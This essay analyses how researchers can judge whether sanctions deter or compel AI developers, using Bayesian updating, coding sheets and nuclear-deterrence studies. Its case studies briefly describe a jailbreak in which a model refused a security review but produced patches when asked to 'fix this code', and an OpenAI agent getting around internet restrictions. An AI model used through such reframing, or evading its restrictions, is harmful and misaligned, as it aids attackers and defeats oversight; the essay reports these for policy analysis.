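With so many episodes to choose from, an analyst can find support for almost any conclusion. Researchers who reason from incentives can narrow the choice by admitting only cases in which the actor's gain, chance of punishment and likely penalty resembled those of an AI developer. AI Impacts points to two differences between AI and nuclear power. Outsiders can soon see that somebody is building a reactor, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Companies can probably also keep more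 of the value they create with AI than with nuclear power. A lower chance of detection and a larger gain both make deterrence harder, so a success rate from nuclear power would probably be too optimistic for AI.

### Projects that nobody heard about

Even a complete list of developers and quarters would have many entries with no recorded episode, and some of those would be quarters when a company quietly dropped a risky project. Researchers could include such a project if a record dated before the decision to drop it shows that the company had planned it and was able to carry it out. They would have to search equally hard at companies that faced no sanction. Otherwise they would find more abandoned projects wherever they expected sanctions to work.

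One way to create those records is to have developers deposit their plans for each large training run with an independent archive, which would keep them sealed for several years. Researchers could then compare the plans with what the companies did. A company might leave its riskiest ideas out of the files, but it would find it harder to falsely claim afterwards that it had held back.

Researchers could also survey employees in a way that protects them. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether they know of a project the company dropped for fear of a penalty. If 60% answer "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees know of such a project, though nobody can tell which ones. Researchers would not learn how many projects there were, since many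 people might know about the same one.

Where the blanks remain, a study can report a range. Suppose five developers each spend four quarters under a law, for a total of 20 developer-quarters. The records show a violation in four and a planned violation dropped for fear of a penalty in another three. The other 13 are blank. If developers dropped no such plans in the blank quarters, the law deterred three of seven planned violations, or 43%. If they dropped one in each, it deterred 16 of 20, or 80%.

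## When one episode counts for and against deterrence

Researchers can agree on which episodes to study and still disagree about what an episode shows. Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model in June after an export-control directive. Researchers could cite this as evidence that sanctions work, because the company complied within hours, or that they don't, because it had released the model in the first place.

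If one person reads an episode as evidence for deterrence and another reads it as evidence against, they can both be right only if they are making different claims. The probabilities of a claim and its denial add to 100%. If a document raises the chance that fear of a sanction caused a pause from 50% to 60%, it must lower the chance that something else caused it from 50% to 40%.

### Why both sides cite the same episode

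The two sides often mean different kinds of deterrence. If a developer cancels a forbidden release only when the regulator threatens a fine, general deterrence has failed and immediate deterrence has succeeded.

Scholars may also disagree about which stage the developer had reached. Two pairs of scholars had this kind of dispute over Syria's advance into Jordan in 1970, which one pair coded as an attack deterred and the other as an attack reversed.

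Whether a threat counts as a success also depends on how long it must prevent an attack. Egypt's threat in May 1967 kept Israel from attacking Syria for a few weeks at most, while the American warning over Cyprus in 1964 delayed a Turkish invasion for ten years. Only the American warning succeeded if the required period is one year, and neither did if it is 20 years.

Finally, the two sides may be comparing the sanction with different rival explanations. A pause soon after a lawsuit may be good evidence that the developer feared the sanction if the alternative is a routine upgrade, but poor evidence if the alternative is a wish to protect the company's reputation, since the lawsuit would have damaged that too. A middle category such as Danilovic's "compromise" helps to classify partial compliance, but it doesn't show why the developer complied.

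### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between two explanations. It is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the other is true.

Suppose a state sues a developer, and the developer pauses training within two weeks. A researcher thinks a pause caused by the sanction would start that soon 80% of the time. A pause caused by concern for the company's reputation would start that soon 60% of the time, because the lawsuit also made headlines. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. If the researcher thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the probability that the sanction caused the pause is now

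(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%

The timing fits the sanction explanation well but fits the rival almost as well, so the researcher has learned little. A later pause would have had a probability of 20% under the sanction explanation and 40% under the rival, and observing it would have lowered the probability of the sanction explanation to 33%.

The same evidence can support both sides when it counts against a third explanation. Suppose the pause might also have been routine maintenance, which would start within two weeks of the lawsuit only 10% of the time. If each of the three explanations starts at 33%, then given the timing, the probability of the sanction explanation rises to 53% and reputation to 40%, while maintenance falls to 7%. People who favour either of the first two can correctly say that the evidence supports their view. But the chance that something other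 than the sanction caused the pause has fallen from 67% to 47%.

These probabilities are judgements that researchers will dispute. Writing them down at least shows where researchers disagree, and it exposes overconfidence. Someone who moves from 50% to 95% after reading one memo must believe the memo is 19 times as probable under their explanation as under the rival. Ten news reports that repeat one company statement should count as one piece of evidence.

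### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four kinds, according to what finding it or failing to find it would show. The table applies them to the claim that a sanction caused a pause, starting from a 50% probability that the claim is true. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Test | Example | Probability if the sanction caused the pause | Probability if it did not | Chance the sanction was the cause if researchers find the evidence | Chance if they do not |
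|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The pause started within two weeks of the lawsuit | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Hoop | Records show that the managers knew about the threat before they paused | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | A manager wrote that the company would have carried on without the threat | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | A full recording of the private meeting shows the managers pausing because of the threat | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

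An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but rival explanations may pass it too. For example, managers who knew about a lawsuit could still have paused for another reason. Smoking-gun evidence, such as a message saying the company paused because of the lawsuit, strongly supports an explanation. Its absence is only weak evidence against it, because most companies would avoid writing such a message even if it were true. Van Evera's example of a doubly decisive test is a bank camera that films the robbers' faces, which incriminates the guilty and clears everyone else.

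The tests differ by degree, and the same document can fall into different categories depending on the circumstances. For example, a memo blaming the threat might be only a straw in the wind if lawyers drafted it for a future trial. No test takes a probability to 0% or 100%, because records can be forged, lost or misread.

### When a theory may change

A theory that fits every outcome gets no support from any of them. Defenders of the selection argument risk holding such a theory if they count both obedience and defiance as evidence that threats work. In the lawsuit example, the researcher started at 50% confidence, with a 70% chance of seeing an early pause and rising to 57%, and a 30% chance of seeing a later one and falling to 33%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 50%, the same as the starting confidence, so one result can raise confidence only if the other would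 lower it.

But researchers shouldn't drop a theory the first time it fails. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule something out, and that scientists may save it with a new assumption only if the assumption makes the theory easier to test. Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, judged a theory's revisions as a series. He called the series progressive if it predicted new facts and some of them turned out to be true, and degenerating if it only explained away known failures.

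Such revisions have both succeeded and failed in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit. That revision was also legitimate, because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

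TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluating higher education programmes, advises researchers to test more new implications the more they revise a hypothesis, to avoid "just so" stories.

Suppose a threat fails and its defender says the developer had never heard of it. That is a fair revision if the defender then predicts that developers who know about the threat will comply more often, and checks this on other cases. If the defender instead says the developer must have been determined, with no evidence except its defiance, the defender has made no new prediction to check.

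### Fable 5 as a failure to deter a release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and within three days officials wanted it withdrawn. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that Fable refused to review code for security problems but produced patches when asked to "fix this code". An attacker could use the patches to locate the flaws.

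This is a failure of deterrence only if Anthropic faced a threat before the release, and the evidence suggests that it didn't. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that the American and British governments had both reviewed the model before its launch.

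*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic might have feared export controls in general, but it had little reason to expect a sanction with no known precedent. The best code is therefore "no prior threat", though an official warning from before 9 June would change that to "failure".

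A defender of deterrence could reply that the threat became credible only in June and that later developers would respond to it. This revision is legitimate because it yields a prediction. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the directive amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House. If so, developers should have started clearing their models with officials before release.

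OpenAI seems to have done this soon afterwards. CEPA reports that it limited the initial release of its most advanced model, citing the White House's concerns about hacking. But *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview of GPT-5.6 as mandated by the government, so OpenAI may have been following an instruction. Another, earlier cause was an executive order of 2 June, which had already called for a voluntary framework for evaluating such models, as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The preview is therefore only weak evidence of deterrence.

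### Fable 5 as successful compellence

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the directive. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not provide details of the threat.

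Both accounts agree that Anthropic left the models running until the directive arrived that evening, so a coder should record a failed request and a successful sanction. If officials had named export controls as the penalty during those calls, the coder should also record a failed threat.

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. The directive therefore clearly caused the shutdown, even though the shutdown went further than the directive required.

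The later changes need more evidence, because Anthropic might have planned them anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and to have staff work alongside the evaluators.

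In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) of 12 June, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor. It seems unlikely that the company would have annoyed its customers within three weeks to block something it considered minor, unless it wanted the controls lifted. But Anthropic says it regularly updates its classifiers as it learns about new jailbreaks, so it might have made a smaller change later anyway. An engineering plan from 10 or 11 June could settle this.

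Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests other reasons for cooperating, including federal contracts and a planned stock market listing. The contracts look like a weak motive, since Harris and Cho put the main Pentagon award at $200 million, while Anthropic said in May that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. The listing is a stronger motive, but it isn't really a rival explanation to deterrence. Investors would worry that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again, which makes the sanction more costly to the company.

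"Success" here means only that Anthropic did what officials wanted, which may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, wrote that the jailbreak "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model less useful to defenders.

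### Whether it was a safety sanction at all

A sanction for unsafe AI development needs a stated rule that the developer broke, and nobody has identified one in this case. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and officials probably relied on a 2018 law that lets them impose controls by private letter. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that the executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models.

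An older export control covered the files of some advanced models, but the administration had already said it would not enforce the rule that contained it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the control in November.

The directive was therefore a sanction, but the public record doesn't support coding it as a sanction for unsafe AI development. The letter could justify that coding if it cited a rule and a missing safeguard.

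Officials may still have acted out of concern for safety. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that one official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another security motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it.

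Many critics called the directive unjustified. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against it, arguing that other models could do similar work. CyberScoop quotes experts who said the research had not shown anyone using Fable 5 to reach dangerous new capabilities.

This is good evidence that the directive was a mistake, but weak evidence about why officials issued it. Officials who were sincerely alarmed and had a day to decide could easily have made the same mistake as officials who wanted to punish the company, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

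Unequal treatment is more informative. The R Street Institute notes that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. This difference in treatment is more likely if officials were targeting Anthropic, though one official told Axios that other models fell below the level of capability that worried the administration. Kahn reports that an unnamed source suggested Anthropic had made the dispute worse by hiring Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". If officials' own messages confirmed this, it would be close to a smoking gun for a political motive.

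Court rulings on the Pentagon's blacklisting add little, because a different department issued the June directive, over a different dispute. According to Harris and Cho, a judge permanently blocked one designation in August, partly because it violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and an appeals court upheld the other in September.

| Reading of the directive | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
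|---|---|---|
| Failure to deter the release | A warning to Anthropic before 9 June that it would face controls | Messages from before the release in which officials approved it |
| Success in compelling changes | A government list of required changes that matches what Anthropic did | A plan for the same classifier and commitments from before 12 June |
| Not a safety sanction | Messages that discuss punishing Anthropic, or a letter that names no safeguard | A letter that cites a rule and a missing safeguard, or similar action against other developers |

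### A voluntary pause

OpenAI's pause of 25 September is harder to classify because no authority had publicly demanded it, and OpenAI had both legal and safety reasons to stop.

The timing of the pause fits the incident of 20 September, when an agent got around internet restrictions, better than it fits Florida's lawsuit, which was almost four months old. But OpenAI might have worried about the incident because prosecutors would hear about it. Since training was already under way, any effect of legal pressure would be compellence (getting OpenAI to stop) rather than deterrence (keeping it from starting). The result is "undetermined". The most useful evidence would be internal messages from 20 to 25 September showing whether managers discussed legal risk before they decided, and whether they would have paused without that risk.

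### A coding sheet

The sheet below separates questions that people tend to conflate in these disputes. A coder fills in one sheet for each threat or sanction and sets the time limit before looking up the outcome. The example uses a limit of 30 days.

| Item | What to record | Fable 5 directive | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule breached | The rule, its date and the safeguard it requires | None published | OpenAI's own safety requirements; no breach of law established |
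| Threat known beforehand | When the developer learned of the threat, and how | No threat found before the release; demand to withdraw on 12 June | Lawsuit and state demands, but no known threat about this training |
| Intent | Evidence from before the threat that the developer planned the act | Clear, because it had released the models | Clear, because training was under way |
| Stage | Planned, prepared, begun or finished when the threat arrived | Finished release, with the models still in use | Begun |
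| Outcome | Full, partial or no compliance with the demand | Full: disabled the models, then blocked the jailbreak | Paused, but nobody had publicly demanded it |
| Time limit | The date on which the coder judges the outcome | 12 July: models back in use with the new classifier | 25 October: undetermined without a record of whether training had resumed |
| Rival causes | Each other explanation, with a likelihood ratio for the main evidence | Routine updates, desire to protect the stock market listing from other risks | The agent's escape, failed tests of GPT-6.1 Astra |
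| Result | Success, partial success, failure, no prior threat or undetermined, with a separate entry for each kind of deterrence and for compellence | Deterrence: no prior threat. Compellence: success | Undetermined |

Coders can choose "undetermined" for any item, but they should name the document or fact that would settle the item. Otherwise they may choose "undetermined" for every difficult case. A study should also report how many results are undetermined, and what its success rate would be if all of them were successes and if all of them were failures.

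### Checking the coders against each other

In blind double coding, two people fill in the sheet separately without knowing how the episode ended. One pair could code the rule, threat, intent and stage, and a different pair could then code the outcome. The researchers should calculate how often the coders agree before anyone discusses the differences, and publish the original answers with the final ones.

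Coders would probably recognise Fable 5, but researchers can measure the effect of hindsight by giving other coders lesser-known episodes with either the real ending or an invented one. If coders who read that a developer backed down are less likely to think it ever intended to break the rule, hindsight is affecting their answers.

Raw agreement can mislead because two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

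κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of episodes on which the coders agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders agree on 15 of 20 episodes, so *A* is 75%. One codes 50% as successes, 30% as failures and 20% as undetermined. The other codes 60%, 20% and 20%. Their chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 40%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.58.

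Now suppose each coder calls 18 of the 20 episodes successes, and they agree on how to classify 18 of the 20. They agree 90% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.44. Most of their agreement is on easy successes, so it doesn't show that they can tell a success from a failure.

With the 11 episodes of 2026, one more disagreement would lower raw agreement by nine percentage points, so any kappa would be very imprecise. Coders could first practise on older cases, such as Huth and Russett's crises or a sample of economic sanctions, and rewrite any item they keep disagreeing on. Even a high kappa would not prove the coders right, since two coders taught to read company statements by the same person may make the same mistakes.

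## How far a few cases can move a forecast

Even careful coders will disagree about how to classify a case or two. Such disagreements can change the conclusion of a study of ten cases, though they would hardly matter in a study of several hundred.

### Ten invented cases

Suppose one of five developers facing a credible sanction breaks a safety rule, compared with four of five facing no sanction. With so few developers, even a difference this large could be due to chance.

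Fisher's exact test measures how likely chance alone is to produce such a difference. If the sanction had no effect, any five of the ten developers were equally likely to be the violators, and there are 252 ways to choose five from ten. In 26 of them, at most one violator is in the sanctioned group. In another 26, at most one is in the other group, an equally large difference in the opposite direction. The p-value is therefore 52/252, or about 0.21.

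If a second coder decides that the one violator in the sanctioned group had obeyed the rule, the p-value falls to 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If the coder instead decides that one of the four obedient developers in that group had broken the rule, the p-value rises to 0.52.

The table also gives a likelihood ratio for each version. The ratio compares the claim that the sanction cuts the violation rate from 80% to 20% with the claim that half of all developers break the rule whether or not there is a sanction.

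| Coding | Violations with the sanction | Violations without it | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the first claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.21 | 6.9 | 87% |
| One sanctioned violation recoded as obedience | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.048 | 27 | 96% |
| One sanctioned developer recoded as a violator | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 63% |

A p-value of 0.21 means that if sanctions had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in five. It does not mean that there is a 21% chance that sanctions are useless, and it is not evidence that they fail. If a sanction cut violations from 80% to 20%, a study of five developers in each group would find a significant result only 38% of the time. With three in each group, the p-value could not fall below 0.10 even if every unsanctioned developer broke the rule and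 every sanctioned one obeyed it.

The likelihood ratios show that a result can be informative without being statistically significant. But the ratio of 6.9 is on the high side, because the 80% and 20% in the claim were chosen to match the data. For a claim that the sanction cuts violations from 65% to 35%, the ratio would be 4.

Medical researchers use the fragility index to measure how far a result depends on a few cases. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change to make a significant result non-significant, or the reverse. Here the index is one, as it is in many published trials. *Robustness of Significant Dichotomous Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of Covid treatment trials, found that 28 of 120 significant results depended on a single patient.

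However, Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fragility measures for typical cases* that the index can mislead because the patients whose outcomes could reverse the result may be unusual. In their simulated trial of 800 people, changing seven outcomes would make the result significant, but all seven would have to come from 15 particular patients. Similarly, a coder could make the sanction's effect significant by changing the outcome of either of two developers, but changing any of the other eight would raise the p-value to 0.52. Researchers should therefore say which cases are in dispute and recalculate the result with those outcomes changed.

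### Coding error and sampling error

Disagreement about how to code cases can matter more than the number of cases. Of the two best-known counts of military deterrence, one found 34 successes in 58 crises (59%) and the other found 2 in 10 (20%).

Suppose a forecaster begins with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the average of the forecaster's updated beliefs, called the posterior mean, is

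(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The estimated rate is 35/60, or 58%, for Huth and Russett's 58 crises and 3/12, or 25%, for Lebow and Stein's ten. If the coding is right and the cases are independent, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 46% and 70% for the 58 crises, and between 6% and 52% for the ten.

Sampling error therefore moves the first estimate by about 12 percentage points in either direction, but switching to the other coding moves it by 33 points. If the forecaster trusts the two codings equally, the average estimate is 42%, and about three-quarters of the variance (a measure of how spread out the possible rates are) comes from the difference between the codings.

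Some of this gap exists because Lebow and Stein kept so few crises. But Pape's rereading of 115 economic sanctions cases lowered the success rate by about 30 points without changing the number of cases. Sampling error was only about nine points either way, so collecting another hundred cases would have done little to resolve that dispute.

### Simulating the disputed codings

Researchers can include doubts about coding in their calculations. A study of nuclear crises shows how.

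The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent is more likely to win a crisis. His data covered 26 pairs of opponents between 1946 and 2001. He counted each pair twice, once from each side, for 52 observations.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, first checked Kroenig's statistics without changing his coding of any crisis. His method was supposed to allow for the double entries, but a faulty variable sorted them into 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing this raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.039. A better correction for small samples raised it to 0.072.

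Higgins and colleagues then listed seven codings they considered doubtful. For example, Kroenig had counted the 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, based on Henry Kissinger's memoirs. Higgins and colleagues called it a stalemate, partly because Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. They also removed France from the coding of the 1961 Berlin crisis because it had no nuclear arsenal until 1964.

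Instead of insisting on their own version, they asked how much a reader would have to believe it before Kroenig's finding stopped being significant. Suppose a reader gives each revision a 20% chance of being right. For each disputed entry, a computer picks the revised coding 20% of the time and the original 80% of the time. Higgins and colleagues reran the analysis on 200 datasets made in this way, then combined the results. The variance of the combined estimate is

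*V* = *A* + *B* × (1 + 1/*m*)

where *A* is the average variance within each dataset, *B* is the variance between the estimates from different datasets, and *m* is the number of datasets. *A* reflects sampling error and *B* reflects doubt about the coding. They repeated this for every level of belief from 0% to 100%, in steps of five points.

| Revisions considered | Belief at which the finding stops being significant at the 10% level |
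|---|---|
| All seven | About 5% |
| All except those on India and Pakistan | About 20% |
| Only the outcomes of the Korean War and the 1969 border clash | About 50% |

The 5% figure is less damaging to the finding than it looks, because the p-value was already 0.072 before any recoding and had to rise only slightly to pass 0.10. The last row matters more, because it means that someone undecided about just two crises could not rule out chance. These results don't show that a larger arsenal is useless. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having weapons that could survive a first strike, but they urged caution about that too because there were so few crises.

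The simulation also treats each disputed coding as a separate coin toss, which may understate the uncertainty. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019) discusses whether the United States had a military reason to strike first in the Cuban missile crisis. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald had coded the crisis as one in which it did not, but Brendan Green and Austin Long think it did. Green and Long suggest that analysts often settle ambiguous cases in favour of the theory they already hold, which would tilt an analyst's disputed codings in the same direction.

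An analyst's doubtful codings may err in the same direction. Suppose a study of 20 AI episodes has ten clear successes and four disputed ones. If a separate coin toss settles each disputed episode, the success rate will usually be close to 60%. If all four codings depend on whether the coder trusts company statements, the rate will be either 50% or 70%. Researchers who simulate alternative codings should therefore also run the simulation with related codings switched together.

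### Episodes that are not independent

Entering the ten invented cases twice would give 2 violations in 10 cases with the sanction and 8 in 10 without it. The p-value would fall from 0.21 to 0.02, although the duplicates would add no new evidence.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, objected that Kroenig's study turned 20 crises into 52 observations. They compared this to an exit poll that lists each voter twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other.

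Splitting a crisis into separate entries for each pair of countries can reverse what it seems to show. By one account, the Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 although the United States had more nuclear weapons, so the crisis counts against Kroenig's theory. But the Soviet Union had more weapons than Britain or France, so separate entries for those two countries produced four observations in the theory's favour.

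Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that researchers normally count participants because both sides in a crisis, or neither, may achieve their goals. He added that the pattern also held when he counted crises. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 55% of the 20 crises, and the state with the smaller one in 20%. That is a reasonable defence of the pattern, but 20 crises still provide less evidence than 52 would.

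AI episodes can overlap in several ways, such as by involving the same company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena to OpenAI as part of an existing investigation. A researcher could list the investigation, the subpoena and the later lawsuit as three official actions, but they involve one authority, one company and largely the same attack.

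Developers may also share a contractor. Suppose three developers hire the same contractor to build their test environments, and a state sues one of the developers. If the contractor then tightens security for all three, the researcher may record three developers responding to the lawsuit when a single contractor made the change.

Companies with no business ties can still act alike because they follow the same news. If four developers delay releases in the week after a major attack, they may all be reacting to the headlines. A lawsuit filed that week would appear to have influenced all four, even if it had no effect.

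A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. If *n* episodes are all equally related, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. OpenAI appears in at least eight of the 11 episodes of 2026. If *ρ* is 0.5, those eight are worth about 1.8 independent episodes, and if it is 0.2 they are worth about 3.3. Nobody can measure *ρ* reliably from eight episodes, so researchers should try several values.

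### A question with a date

A forecast is only useful if people can later agree on whether it came true. A question about California's lawsuit might read:

> Will OpenAI agree, by 31 December 2028, to a binding new safeguard in how it tests or monitors its models, in a settlement of the lawsuit California filed on 16 November 2026?

The resolution rule would say what counts:

- The answer is yes if both sides have signed a settlement by the end of that day in California, and its public text requires at least one safeguard that OpenAI had not announced before 16 November 2026.
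- The answer is no if the settlement only involves money, if its terms are secret, or if OpenAI adopts the safeguard voluntarily.
- An order that the court imposes over OpenAI's objections also counts as no, and needs a question of its own.
- The court's public records settle any dispute about dates or terms.

The rule does not mention OpenAI's motives, so people who disagree about them can still agree on the answer. The question is about compellence, so a yes would not show that the lawsuit had deterred any other developer.

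### From base rates to a range

The forecaster starts with the success rates of several groups of similar cases, and can give a low weight to any group that is a poor comparison. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects to this kind of reasoning about nuclear crises, arguing that treating them as "interchangeable data points" leaves out the personalities, miscalculations and accidents that decided them. Lawsuits also differ from one another, but a forecaster who rejects every comparison still needs a starting estimate.

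Economic sanctions, threats of economic sanctions, and sanctions against existing nuclear weapons programmes each partly resemble California's case. The middle column of the table below gives the most weight to economic sanctions because the lawsuit has already begun. It gives some weight to threats because the court has not yet ordered anything, and the least to nuclear programmes because OpenAI is not a government worried about its survival.

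The forecaster then updates this starting point with evidence about AI companies. Anthropic promised new safeguards within three weeks of the June directive, but it kept its limits and sued when the Pentagon blacklisted it. OpenAI's statement that it will keep working with California is weak evidence, because a company might well say that whether it meant to settle or to fight. These facts might justify a likelihood ratio of 1.2, though a sceptic could choose 0.7 and an optimist 2.

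| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on economic sanctions (34%) | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Weight on threats of economic sanctions (21%) | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Weight on sanctions against nuclear programmes (14%) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted base rate | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Likelihood ratio for the AI evidence | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Forecast | 15% | 30% | 45% |

To apply the ratio, the forecaster first converts the base rate to odds. In the middle column, the base rate of 26% is odds of 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 0.42, which convert back to a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%.

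The weights and ratios are judgements, but writing them down lets a critic change one and see how the forecast moves. For example, someone who accepts Pape's coding would replace the 34% with 4%, which lowers the bottom of the range from 15% to about 10%. Someone who expects the case to continue past 2028 would also choose a lower figure, since the older studies did not set a two-year limit. The published forecast might therefore be 30%, with a range from 10% to 45%.

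The range matters because an average can hide a real disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found extraordinary uncertainty in forecasts of nuclear escalation, which it attributed mainly to disagreement about how escalation works rather than to flaws in forecasting. Two people whose forecasts for OpenAI are 10% and 45% may likewise disagree about whether companies respond to lawsuits at all, and readers could not see that from the average of 28%.

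New cases should then move the base rate, and they should move it further when the older research is less relevant. Suppose three unrelated AI developers settle similar lawsuits on a state's terms. A forecaster who gives the older research the weight of ten AI cases would raise the base rate from 26% to 43%, because 2.6 successes in 10 become 5.6 in 13. One who gives it the weight of 50 would raise the rate only to 30%. If the three lawsuits all involved one company and counted as 1.5 independent cases, the first forecaster would raise the rate only to 36%. Forecasters should choose these weights before the cases arrive, so that they cannot adjust the weights to protect an opinion.

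### A register of cases coded in advance

Researchers could learn more from the next few years if they started collecting cases before anyone knew the outcomes. Each quarter, coders would open an entry in a public register for every developer that a law covers. They would publish a dated coding sheet with the outcome left blank, and other coders would fill it in once the time limit had passed. Nobody could then quietly drop a case or redefine success.

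California already collects some of the necessary information. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Ziosi writes in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that one of the law's aims is to produce evidence for future policy.

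According to the law firm ZwillGen, the office must publish an annual report on incidents starting in 2027, but with anonymized and combined figures. Readers won't be able to tell whether ten incidents happened at ten developers or at one, or whether they came before or after a threat of sanctions. The office could let independent researchers link the original records under a confidentiality agreement.

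A register also needs someone to check what developers report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers that get more press coverage would then seem to break the law more often. Inspecting developers chosen at random would reduce this bias.

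Even with a good register, researchers would need years of data to test whether a sanction works. If a sanction cut violations from 50% to 20% of developer-quarters, they would need about 45 developer-quarters with the sanction and 45 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Five developers provide 20 developer-quarters a year, so collecting the data would take four and a half years, or longer if each developer's behavior is similar from one quarter to the next.

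### Comparing developers by exposure

Researchers could also compare developers that face different penalties for the same conduct. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to publish a transparency report. But the Review describes the penalty of up to $1 million as applying to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

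Suppose large developers published such reports for 50% of their releases before the law and 90% afterwards, while smaller ones went from 40% to 60%. The smaller developers' 20-point rise is an estimate of how much the large developers' rate would have risen without the penalty. The penalty would then account for the other 20 points of the large developers' 40-point rise, if nothing else affected the two groups differently.

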